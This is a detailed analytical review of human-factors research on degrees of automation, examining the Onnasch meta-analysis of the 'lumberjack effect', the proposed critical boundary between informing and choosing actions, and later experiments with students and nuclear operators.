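Onnasch and colleagues averaged the correlations for each outcome, giving every experiment the same weight. A negative average for workload means people reported less workload at higher degrees of automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | −0.82 | +1.00 |
| Failure recovery | 9 | −0.34 | −1.00 | +0.33 |
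| Second task, routine | 8 | +0.29 | 0 | +0.91 |
| Second task, after a failure | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | −1.00 | +0.91 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −1.00 | +0.60 |

The result is clearest for routine performance, where 12 of the 16 correlations are positive, three are zero and one is negative. One would expect this, since engineers don't usually keep automation that makes performance worse.

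Only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery. Three are the navigation task, the robot arm and the ten-level box game. Lorenz and colleagues ran two more, both published in 2002. The other four are Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) test of air traffic controllers, one experiment each by Röttger and colleagues (2009) and Reichenbach and colleagues (2011), and the first of two by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

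| Experiment | τ for failure recovery |
|---|---|
| Reichenbach and colleagues | −1.000 |
| Endsley and Kiris (navigation) | −0.837 |
| Manzey and colleagues | −0.816 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley (robot arm) | −0.408 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, 2002a | −0.333 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 |
| Röttger and colleagues | 0 |
| Endsley and Kaber (box game) | +0.025 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, 2002b | +0.333 |

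Recovery got worse with more automation in five experiments, and the correlation was strong in three of them. Automation also affected recovery in the box game, but the correlation was near zero because the differences did not follow the ranking of automation levels. Students recovered well at some levels and badly at neighbouring ones.

More automation can also help people recover from failures. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people recovered better after using an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. They had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, which may have kept them informed. But the conditions also differed in time pressure, and people improved a good deal with practice, so the cause is uncertain.

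Onnasch and colleagues report that the correlation was higher for routine performance than for recovery in eight of the nine experiments. Their table gives both values for only eight experiments, because it has no routine result for the navigation task, and the pattern holds in seven of those. Either way, the pattern supports only the weaker reading of the tree image, in which the gap between routine performance and recovery grows.

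### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Onnasch and colleagues tested whether the average correlation for recovery differed from zero, treating the nine correlations as nine observations. The p-value was 0.031. This is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

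That test was one-tailed, so it counted only averages in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test also counts equally large averages in the opposite direction, which doubles the p-value. One-tailed tests make sense when nobody would care about an opposite result. The two-tailed test is fairer here because a designer would want to know if more automation improved recovery, and at least one earlier experiment had suggested that it might.

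The last two columns below are our own calculations from the correlations in the published table.

| Outcome | Published p | One-tailed p, recalculated | Two-tailed p, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Failure recovery | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Second task, routine | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Reported workload | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.225 |
| Situation awareness | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.101 |

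Only the result for routine performance is significant in the two-tailed test. By our calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for recovery runs from −0.69 to +0.02, so the nine results are compatible with anything from a strong decline to no effect.

The awareness result is weaker than the article reports. Its one-tailed p-value is 0.0503, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the article gives 0.049 in the table and 0.04 in the text. The published p-value for workload is half the correct value, perhaps because somebody halved a one-tailed value by mistake. The text gives the average for the second task as +0.03, but the eight values in the table average +0.29. These errors don't affect the recovery result, whose published p-value matches the data.

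One workload entry may have the wrong sign. The table lists a τ of +0.80 for the box game, meaning that workload rose with the degree of automation. But Endsley and Kaber found lower workload when the computer shared or took over selection, which happened mostly at the higher levels. If the sign should be negative, the average for workload becomes −0.38 and its two-tailed p-value falls to about 0.05. The evidence that automation reduces workload would then be stronger than it appears in the article.

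There are only nine experiments, so adding or removing one can change the conclusion about recovery. Leaving out any one of the three with the strongest declines raises the one-tailed p-value to about 0.065.

Adding a study could have the opposite effect. Li, Wickens and colleagues ran another experiment with a simulated robot arm, which was still unpublished when the meta-analysis appeared. People steered the arm by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. After hours of practice without faults, the line led the arm into a table. Wickens reports that people using the autopilot had the best routine performance but did worst on this trial, while the guidance line alone impaired performance very little. The meta-analysis includes the experiment but has no recovery value for it, presumably because the automation gave wrong guidance but kept running.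 Counting it as a tenth recovery result lowers the two-tailed p-value to about 0.03.

Whether the result is significant therefore depends partly on what counts as a failure. More automation probably does make recovery harder on average, since five of the nine correlations are negative and only one is clearly positive. But the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that automation helps while it works. Onnasch and colleagues wrote that their results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack hypothesis. That is too strong for the half of the hypothesis about failures.

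The nine results may also be less independent than the test assumes. Endsley co-wrote three of the nine articles. Manzey and colleagues, like Reichenbach and colleagues, used essentially the same task as one of the Lorenz experiments, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. If something about that simulation makes recovery unusually hard after a lot of automation, that would affect several of the nine values.

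### What the ranks leave out

The experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how much information is lost when results are converted to ranks. They trained 56 engineering students to find and manage faults in the life-support system, then divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, the third had an aid that also listed what to do, and the fourth had an aid that also carried out the listed actions once the student agreed. The groups worked this way for three 40-minute blocks, took a short break, and then all worked a final block by hand.

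The researchers compared this final block with an earlier manual one on three measures. The share of correct diagnoses and the time students needed to identify a fault did not depend on which aid they had used. The third measure was how long the oxygen level stayed out of range. Students who had used either of the two simpler aids improved considerably on it, while those who had used the most automated aid got slightly worse. This difference was significant after the researchers pooled the two simpler-aid groups, and they called the evidence "weak".

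In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a τ of −0.816 for recovery, which is the value whenever two conditions tie and the most automated one is worse. Because τ depends only on the order of the conditions, it would have been the same if the students with the most automated aid had let the oxygen run out every time. The two measures that showed no difference did not bring τ closer to zero, because adding ties to a ranking doesn't change its order.

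The average of −0.34 measures how consistently recovery got worse as automation increased, not how many seconds people lost or how many more mistakes they made. An engineer weighing faster routine work against slower recovery needs those two quantities and an estimate of how often the automation will fail.

Small experiments push the correlations towards zero, because real differences often fail to reach significance and are counted as ties. By our calculation, an experiment with 14 people in each of two groups would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in four. Onnasch and colleagues recognised that they might have underestimated some trends for this reason. But an experiment with several measures has several chances to find a significant difference by luck, and one such difference is enough to break a tie. We don't know which error is larger.

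### Any automation or more automation?

Because manual control is included as rank 0, a correlation can be strong even if the degree of automation makes no difference. Manzey and colleagues' results for situation awareness are an example. Near the end of the blocks with automation, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. It misled 43 percent of the students whose aid only made diagnoses, 50 percent of those whose aid also listed actions, and 36 percent of those whose aid carried them out. These differences were not significant. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

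Having an aid clearly mattered here, but how much the aid did made no detectable difference. Yet the experiment has a τ of −0.707 for situation awareness, which counts as strong evidence that awareness falls as the degree of automation rises. The formula gives this value when the manual group does best and the three aids tie. Three of the six pairs are then ties and the other three disagree, so τ = −3/√(6 × 3) = −0.707. If we entered 0 instead, the average for awareness would shrink to −0.23 (one-tailed p = 0.09).

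The recovery value for the same experiment doesn't have this problem, since it compares only the three groups that had used an aid. But Endsley and Kiris included manual control among their five levels. Their τ of −0.837 equals −7/√70, which is what we would get if people recovered best after manual control, worst after full automation and equally well after the three levels between. Other orders would produce the same number, so this is only a possible reading.

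If the navigation experiment is right, people recovered less well at intermediate levels of automation than after manual control, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but better than after full automation, as Endsley and Kiris argued. Recovery would have been no worse at the highest of these intermediate levels than at the lowest.

### Could there still be a best level in the middle?

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no level of automation is clearly best, because each increase seems to raise the risk of poor recovery. They doubted simple advice such as choosing "medium" automation. But τ detects only a general tendency to rise or fall, so it can't show whether every increase makes recovery worse.

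Suppose three experiments each compare a low, a medium and a high degree of automation. In the first, recovery gets worse with each increase in automation, so τ is −1. In the second, recovery is equally good at the low and medium degrees and worse at the high one, so τ is −0.816. In the third, recovery is best at the medium degree and equally poor at the other two, so τ is 0 because the improvement from low to medium cancels the decline from medium to high.

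These results would have different implications for a designer. With the second, a designer could increase automation to the medium degree without loss, while with the third, the medium degree would be the best choice. In the meta-analysis, the second would look almost the same as a steady decline, and the third would look like no effect. Onnasch and colleagues described a case like the second, in which recovery stays level until automation becomes quite extensive. Their averages can't rule it out, and they acknowledged that ranks can't show whether the trade-off is a straight line.

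Onnasch and colleagues looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger or weaker. The only one they found was whether the systems in an experiment crossed from analysing information to choosing an action, and that comparison rests on six experiments. The number of tasks and the design of the display made no apparent difference. Expertise made none either, though all but four experiments used students as participants. Such comparisons split an already small set of experiments, so they could easily miss a real difference. The researchers declined to conclude that good displays are useless.

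In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning applied the same ranking method to their own experiment but wrote that they had "lingering questions" about the method's validity. Their main objection is that few of the 18 experiments involved professionals doing realistic work.

### Does lost awareness explain the worse recovery?

Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people recover less well because they have lost track of the situation. Choosing actions helps people remember what is going on, and they lose that help when a machine chooses for them. This explanation builds on the argument about passive processing, but the combined results support it only loosely.

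Six experiments have values for both recovery and awareness. Both got worse with more automation in the navigation task, the robot-arm experiment and the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, though the decline in awareness in the last one seems to come from having any aid at all rather than from more automation. Metzger and Parasuraman found no change in either. In the box game, awareness improved while recovery showed no overall trend. Recovery declined most in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, where awareness did not change.

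The awareness outcome is also a mixture, combining SAGAT scores, people's ratings of their own awareness, and errors such as following wrong advice. Someone may follow wrong advice without having lost track of the situation. In the life-support experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, so they may not have taken in the information, or they may have trusted the aid over what they saw. Wickens later described the effect on awareness as "weak (although significant)" and warned that its correlation with performance does not prove causation.

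Two later meta-analyses use more data, but neither repeats the comparison of recovery across degrees of automation, for which the nine correlations from 2014 remain the main statistical summary. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and finds that people with better situation awareness tend to perform somewhat better. That makes poor awareness a plausible explanation for poor recovery, but the finding concerns task performance in general, and skill may account for both awareness and performance. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combine studies of drivers' workload, where they look and what else they do at the wheel.

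## Where does more automation begin to hurt recovery, and why?

Onnasch and colleagues proposed that recovery suffers most when a machine goes from informing a person to choosing an action for them. They called this step the critical boundary. It lies between information analysis and action selection in the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues. For example, a program that identifies blood infections would cross it by also recommending an antibiotic.

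One reason to expect a change at that point is that a doctor who receives only a diagnosis still has to think about what to do. Another is that a diagnosis is either right or wrong, whereas the best treatment depends partly on how bad it would be to treat a healthy patient or leave a sick one untreated. The program's designers may have weighed those outcomes differently from the doctor.

### The boundary rests on two experiments

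Six of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis compared systems on both sides of the boundary. In those six, Onnasch and colleagues reported that the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. The average correlation with recovery was much weaker, at −0.34, across all the experiments that measured recovery.

But only two of the six experiments measured recovery. Manzey and colleagues found a value of −0.816 and Reichenbach and colleagues found −1, and the published figure is the average of the two, allowing for rounding. The other four experiments, by Crocoll and Coury (1990), Sarter and Schroeder (2001), Cummings and Mitchell (2007) and Rovira and colleagues (2007), contributed data only on other outcomes. We calculate that the seven recovery values from experiments outside the six average −0.17.

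Both recovery experiments came from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin and tested engineering students on the same simulation. Onnasch and colleagues described their analysis as post hoc, meaning they had not planned it before seeing the results. Two similar experiments can suggest where to look for a boundary, but they can't show that it exists in other kinds of work. Whether they support one even for this simulation depends on which aids they compared.

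### Three aids for a life-support system

The simulated life-support system, AutoCAMS 2.0, automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until one of nine faults, such as a leaking valve, occurs. An alarm then comes on, and the student has to identify the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the student must control the affected part of the system by hand. The student therefore needs to be able to diagnose faults and keep a faulty system stable.

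Most readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and they disappeared after ten seconds. This let the researchers record which readings each student had checked before accepting a diagnosis. Students also had two smaller jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon as soon as it appeared.

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained students in a four-and-a-half-hour session and tested their knowledge of the faults. Before students used an aid, the researchers told them it was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

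In the first block, which everyone did by hand, the four groups diagnosed between 81 and 87 percent of faults correctly. All three aids, from the one that only diagnosed faults to the one that also carried out approved actions, raised this to about 100 percent, while the group without an aid reached 91 percent. The most automated aid brought further benefits:

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommendation | Actions carried out as well |
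|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault, with the aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range, with the aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Manual control of oxygen, last block compared with first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

The shorter time to identify a fault is surprising because all three aids gave the same diagnoses. Students with the most automated aid accepted them sooner, but they still checked them. Across the three groups, students opened about 94 percent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. The groups' checking differed only on the hardest faults, where a full check also required trying some control actions and watching the effect. Students whose aid carried out actions for them tended to skip this step.

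The last row of the table is the relevant one for the critical boundary, which lies between diagnosis and recommendation. Recovery got worse one step after that boundary, when the aid also carried out the actions. The experiment showed no sign of harm at the boundary itself, but the researchers could have missed a small effect because they pooled the two simpler-aid groups and had oxygen data for only 11 of the 14 students who had received recommendations.

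### The same task after a night without sleep

Reichenbach and colleagues compared only two aids, one that diagnosed faults and one that also carried out the repairs once the user approved them. Sixteen students used each aid. Every student worked one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Each session began and ended with a block of manual work.

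While the aids worked, the more automated one protected students from the effects of tiredness. Students using it identified faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas students with the diagnostic aid were slower at night at first. But in the last manual block, only students who had used the more automated aid did considerably worse at night than by day.

The statistical evidence for this pattern is borderline. The p-value is 0.05 for the time taken to identify faults and just under 0.09 for oxygen control, and both tests cover all five blocks, not just the last one. The meta-analysis, which does not account for the size of differences, still gives the experiment the lowest possible value.

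Reichenbach and colleagues did not test an aid that only recommended actions, so their more automated aid differs from the other in two ways. It chooses actions, and it carries them out. Either change could have caused the worse recovery. Theirs is one of the two experiments behind the −0.90. In the other, recovery got worse when the program began to carry out actions.

The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris may also fit a later boundary. Manzey and colleagues say its greatest slowdown occurred under consensual control, where the program acts if the person agrees, and they compare this level to their own most automated aid. The experiment's correlation of −0.837 would also result if people recovered best after manual control, next best after decision support, and equally poorly after the three levels at which the program decides. In that order, which is only one of several possible,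 recovery is worst once the program decides and acts instead of only advising.

### Newer experiments separate noticing from taking over

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) has since tested recovery with far more participants. In the experiment, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic and had to stop aircraft from passing too close to each other. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs needed action. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by having one aircraft climb. In both groups, it missed the same six conflicts out of 30 without warning.

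Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They did not miss significantly more of these conflicts themselves. Resolving a conflict took only a few clicks, so most of the delay probably came from noticing the conflicting pair and judging its path.

This is good evidence that automation that takes actions slows recovery compared with automation that only gives information. It doesn't show where between the two the harm begins, because the experiment tested highlighting aircraft and moving them but not recommending moves.

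In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants tracked and classified vessels around a simulated submarine. They worked either without automation, with automation that recommended classifications, or with automation that made the classifications itself. Late in the task, the automation recommended or made wrong classifications.

People whose automation acted for them were no worse at returning to manual work than people who had never had automation, and their situation awareness was no lower. But they were less likely to notice the automation failure than people who had received recommendations. Right after the failure, their classifications were less accurate than those of people without automation.

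In the submarine task, letting the machine act made people worse at noticing the failure but left their manual skill intact. In the Berlin life-support task, it harmed manual control in a block where the aid was off from the start, so people didn't have to notice it failing. In both experiments, then, moving from recommending to acting could harm recovery, but the ability that suffered was different.

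### Wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information

The strongest evidence for the original boundary comes from a different kind of failure, in which the automation keeps running but is wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do.

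Status and command displays both helped pilots when accurate. Pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than those with no aid. Their performance dropped more with command displays than with status displays, and more when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, this happened mainly because pilots followed the aid even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

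Rovira and colleagues found something similar in simulated military decisions. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid had recommended a specific best decision.

These comparisons isolate the step from informing to recommending much better than the recovery experiments do. But in the Berlin experiments, the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis did not depend on which aid they used. With only 14 or 16 students per group, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. The students were also trained to check the aid and had enough time to do so, while the pilots had to act quickly. People may be most likely to follow a recommendation when they have no time to work out an alternative.

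The level at which automation begins to do harm may depend on how the automation fails. Wrong advice seems to become more dangerous once the automation recommends an action. When the automation stops altogether, the clearest losses appear only if it had been carrying out actions.

### Is "medium" automation best?

Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation because these keep people involved in decisions. Onnasch and colleagues found no level free of risk, but advised more specifically that people should keep some role in both choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern.

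Onnasch, Manzey, Li and Wickens, who wrote the meta-analysis, have also co-written papers that favour intermediate automation. The 2012 article by Onnasch, Manzey and Reichenbach describes medium levels as a compromise between benefits and drawbacks. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li and Wickens's published report of their robot-arm experiment with an autopilot and a guidance line, concludes that a "medium stage" seems preferable.

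The meta-analysis and the two papers are consistent if "best" means the best compromise. According to the meta-analysis, every level of automation has drawbacks, and the two papers recommend a level whose benefits seem to outweigh them. Whether they do depends on how often the automation fails and how much damage a failure does, which none of these experiments measured.

A more practical difficulty is that researchers use "medium" for different kinds of automation. Manzey and colleagues include an aid that recommends actions and leaves the person to carry them out, which is already past the critical boundary. Li and Wickens used the guidance line as their middle condition, and it could count as information or as advice. A hospital that followed the 2012 article would let a program recommend a drug for the doctor to give, while one that treated the critical boundary as a limit would let the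 program go no further than a diagnosis.

The 2012 experiment supports the first hospital's approach if the main worry is that the program will break down, but the experiment with pilots supports the second's if the main worry is wrong advice, which a hospital might well encounter more often than a breakdown.

### Does choosing an action keep people informed?

Onnasch and colleagues explained the critical boundary by the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. In 1978, Slamecka and Graf showed that people remembered words better if they had come up with them from a clue than if they had only read them. Similarly, a doctor who has chosen a drug may remember which readings led to the choice, and would then be better prepared if the program stopped.

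If this is the main cause, awareness and recovery should both drop when the machine begins choosing what to do, and who carries out the choice should matter much less.

The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which either the person or the automation worked out a path. People performed better when the automation proposed the path, but they were less aware of the situation.

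The box game gave the opposite result. Students understood priorities and progress better when the computer shared or took over the choice. The recovery results don't fit well either. In the life-support task, students who had received recommendations recovered as well as those who had chosen their own actions. In both tasks, recovery depended on who had carried out the actions.

Carrying out a recommended action may also help people remember it, because they have to read it, find the right control and watch what happens. Part of the explanation would then still hold, but the important step would be carrying out the action rather than choosing it. Remembering a word on a list is also very different from understanding a system that changes by the minute, and neither of the recovery experiments behind the boundary tested what people remembered about their choices.

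### Where does the freed attention go?

Another explanation is that automation frees up attention, which people then use for other tasks. A doctor who no longer has to choose treatments can see more patients, but will know less about each one. If so, as automation increases, people should do better on a second task and look less closely at the automated one.

Students in the life-support task behaved this way. Those with the most automated aid became better at recording carbon dioxide levels as soon as the aid was available, while those with simpler aids improved more slowly. The students with the most automated aid also skipped parts of the hardest checks. Kaber and Endsley's 2004 gauge-monitoring results fit this pattern too, but response times to the icon in the life-support task did not depend on the aid.

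Attention moved in the other direction at night, when students who had gone without sleep checked their aid more carefully than they did by day. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings instead of 92 percent, spent about three seconds longer before accepting a diagnosis, and were slower to click on the icon in the second task. When the aid gave its one wrong diagnosis, 7 of 16 students followed it by day and only 1 of 16 at night. The students seem to have known that they were tired and guarded against mistakes at the expense of the second task, although Reichenbach and colleagues had thought that tired people might rely on the aid more.

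Attention can therefore decide whether people catch an error. But awareness also fell with automation in the navigation and robot-arm experiments, which had no second task. An idle supervisor might think about something else, though neither experiment measured this. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares people outside the loop with people whose minds wander while they read, and who then understand less of the text.

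Recommendations can also take up attention instead of freeing it. In the submarine task, people who received recommendations did worse on the non-automated tasks than people with no automation, but people whose automation acted for them did not. Reading and judging the recommendations probably took time, and that effort may also be why the people who received them noticed the failure more often.

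### Does a reliable machine make people careless?

The more reliable a machine is, the less reason people have to check it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* uses the term "automation conundrum" for the result, which is that supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable. If complacency is the cause, people should check less as the machine keeps succeeding, and a single failure should make them check more again.

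The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested this with 88 engineering students, who all used the aid that carried out actions. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

| Earlier experience of a wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
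|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early failure of the aid reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20 to 5 percent. Among students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. Students who had experienced the failure slowly regained trust in the aid but kept checking its diagnoses.

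Students who had never seen the aid fail reported more trust as time went on, but, contrary to expectation, fewer of them followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. The overall difference between short and long runs was not significant. Complacency in this experiment seems to have depended much more on whether students had ever seen the aid fail than on how long it had worked.

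Some students made errors even after doing all the necessary checks. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted it, 6 had left out a necessary check. The other 5 had opened every reading, but 4 of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Looking at a reading without taking it in is close to what Endsley and Kiris meant by passive processing, and a rule that requires people to open every reading would not prevent it.

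Complacency doesn't easily explain why the degree of automation matters, since the aids within each experiment were equally reliable. People might still trust a machine more because it does more. Griffiths and colleagues found this in their air traffic task, where students gave much higher trust ratings to the automation that resolved conflicts, although both versions missed the same six conflicts.

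But when students in that experiment trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were more likely to catch its next miss. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that people recovered more slowly after their trust rose, but the new one did not replicate this. People may trust a machine more because they have stopped watching it or because they have learned where it goes wrong, and we can't tell which from a trust rating.

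### Do people lose the skill, or never gain it?

Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade leads to the most specific prediction. People should get worse at the tasks the machine has taken over and stay good at the tasks they still practise. The loss should grow over months, and better alarms or displays should do little to prevent it.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues closely fits the first part of this. Only the aid that controlled the system for students harmed their ability to control it by hand. All three aids made diagnoses, but students in every group remained good at diagnosing. They had kept practising by checking the aids' diagnoses against the readings, which requires much of the same knowledge as making a diagnosis. A student who had accepted every diagnosis without checking it might have done worse.

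Still, these students were beginners, so their poor result after using the most automated aid looks more like missed practice than lost skill. For a hospital, the concern would be more about training new doctors on automated systems than about experienced doctors forgetting what they know.

Lack of practice explains other results less well. In the submarine task, people returned to manual work without a measurable loss, even though the automation had done that work for them. In the sleep experiment, recovery at night was worse with the more automated aid, both in controlling oxygen and in identifying faults. Lack of practice at control can't easily explain the slower diagnosis, because both aids had given students the same help with diagnosis.

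Two hours with an aid is far too short to test how skills fade over months or years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged this and thought their weak recovery result might understate the problem in real work.

### Why awareness sometimes rises with automation

More automation probably affects awareness in two opposing ways. It takes away work, such as choosing actions, that makes people think about the situation, but it also gives them more time to think about it. Adding automation may therefore reduce awareness in some cases and improve it in others.

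More automation should then raise awareness if people were previously too busy to follow what was happening and they spend the time it frees on the same task. This was the case in the box game and perhaps with Lorenz and colleagues' veto aid. Awareness should fall if another job takes up the freed time, or if people had studied the situation mainly to make the decision, as they may have in the navigation task.

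The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues supports the idea that being busy hurts recovery. For each point a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds that they would catch the automation's next miss fell by a factor of 1.75. This also held among students whose automation resolved conflicts for them, who might be expected to suffer from having too little to do.

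Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment is harder to fit in, because awareness rose there without a fall in reported workload.

Mixed results are easy to explain after the fact by calling one task busy and another slow. A proper test would run a single task at a fast and a slow pace and, at each pace, vary whether the person or the automation chooses the actions. If awareness rose with automation at the fast pace and fell at the slow one, that would support this explanation. If it changed in the same direction at both, pace would not explain why the earlier experiments disagree.

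## Does the effect hold for trained professionals in realistic systems?

Most experiments on the lumberjack effect tested students who had learned a simulation a few hours earlier. Nuclear operators have years of training, work in crews, follow written procedures and practise dealing with faults, any of which might help them take over when automation fails. But professionals also have skills to lose, and faults are harder to find in a real control room. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that a typical nuclear control room may have more than 8,000 displays and controls. The effect could therefore be weaker or stronger in real work than in the laboratory.

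Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argue that experiments in realistic work settings show no reliable effect of the degree of automation on performance, workload or awareness. Their own evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway that studies nuclear plant operators in simulators.

### Two experiments with automated procedures

Nuclear operators do much of their work by following procedures, for example to check a pressure, close a valve if the pressure is low, and confirm that the valve has closed. A computerised procedure system can display these steps, gather the readings, judge whether the conditions for the next step are met, or carry out that step. Researchers can therefore change the degree of automation without changing the plant or the task.

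The project ran two such experiments in 2002. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes Jamieson and Skraaning's later reanalysis of both. The first experiment, at the French electricity company EDF, compared three degrees of procedure automation on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. In routine work, people were more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p = 0.014). The degree of automation had no significant effect on their performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload.

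We can infer from the numbers in brackets after the F that the experiment had only six participants. When everyone works under every condition, the first number is one less than the number of conditions, and the second is the first multiplied by one less than the number of participants. Three conditions and six participants therefore give 2 and 10. We calculate that if two degrees of automation had differed by a full standard deviation, an experiment with six people would have had only an even chance of detecting the difference.

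It is also doubtful that these six fully count as professionals. A summary table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators, but Jamieson and Skraaning say elsewhere in the presentation that most were engineers. They worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the procedure system. The experiment supports the claim that automation helps while it works, but provides little evidence about what happens when it fails.

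*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the second experiment, which is the main evidence against the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews each did four runs in a full-scope simulator at Halden, one by hand and one at each of three degrees of procedure automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) described three phases in each run. In the first, lasting about 30 minutes, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the matching relief valves closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, so the crew had to close a separate block valve instead. In the second phase, a disturbance such as a steam leak or a pump failure activated the relief system. In the third, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again.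 Each time, the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. The four runs used different valves and disturbances.

| Outcome | Effect of more automation | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time and task performance | No significant effect | Not significant |
| Reported workload | No significant effect | Not significant |
| Situation awareness | Higher | F(3,63) = 2.68 |
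| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3,63) = 14.69 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse | F(3,63) = 5.12 |

The crews' responses did not change, and their awareness scores went up. Only the operators' own ratings moved in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

The rise in awareness is less certain than it may seem. The overall test for any difference among the four conditions fell just short of significance, with a p-value of about 0.054 by our calculation. A more sensitive test, for a steady rise in scores with the degree of automation, gave p = 0.01, and this trend accounted for 30 percent of the variation. Testing for a trend is reasonable because the lumberjack effect predicts one, though in the other direction. But the overall test's 63 error degrees of freedom (21 × 3) imply that it treated 22 operators as separate sources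 of evidence. These operators worked in eight crews, whose members saw the same events and talked to one another, so they provide less evidence than 22 people working separately.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues responded in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the experiment could not support so strong a conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Endsley raised most of the same objections again in 2024, and Skraaning and Jamieson answered them in a rejoinder that year.

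Wickens and colleagues point out that a valve failed, while the procedure system neither broke down nor gave wrong instructions. If an aid helps crews manage faults and keeps working, a more automated version might well improve their response to a stuck valve. Skraaning and Jamieson say the automation failed to continue because the stuck valve left the conditions for the next step unmet. Endsley, who otherwise criticizes the experiment, rejects Wickens and colleagues' objection and considers the stuck valve representative of many automation failures.

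Even if the stuck valve is realistic, it may make the comparison between degrees of automation uneven. When a procedure system halts just after a valve should have closed, the crew gets a hint about where to look that a crew working by hand doesn't get. More automation could therefore have made the fault easier to find but the plant harder to manage, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

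In their 2018 table of studies with professionals, Jamieson and Skraaning list this experiment's lack of effect on task performance as a result about routine performance, but in their 2020 article they treat it as a result about performance after a failure.

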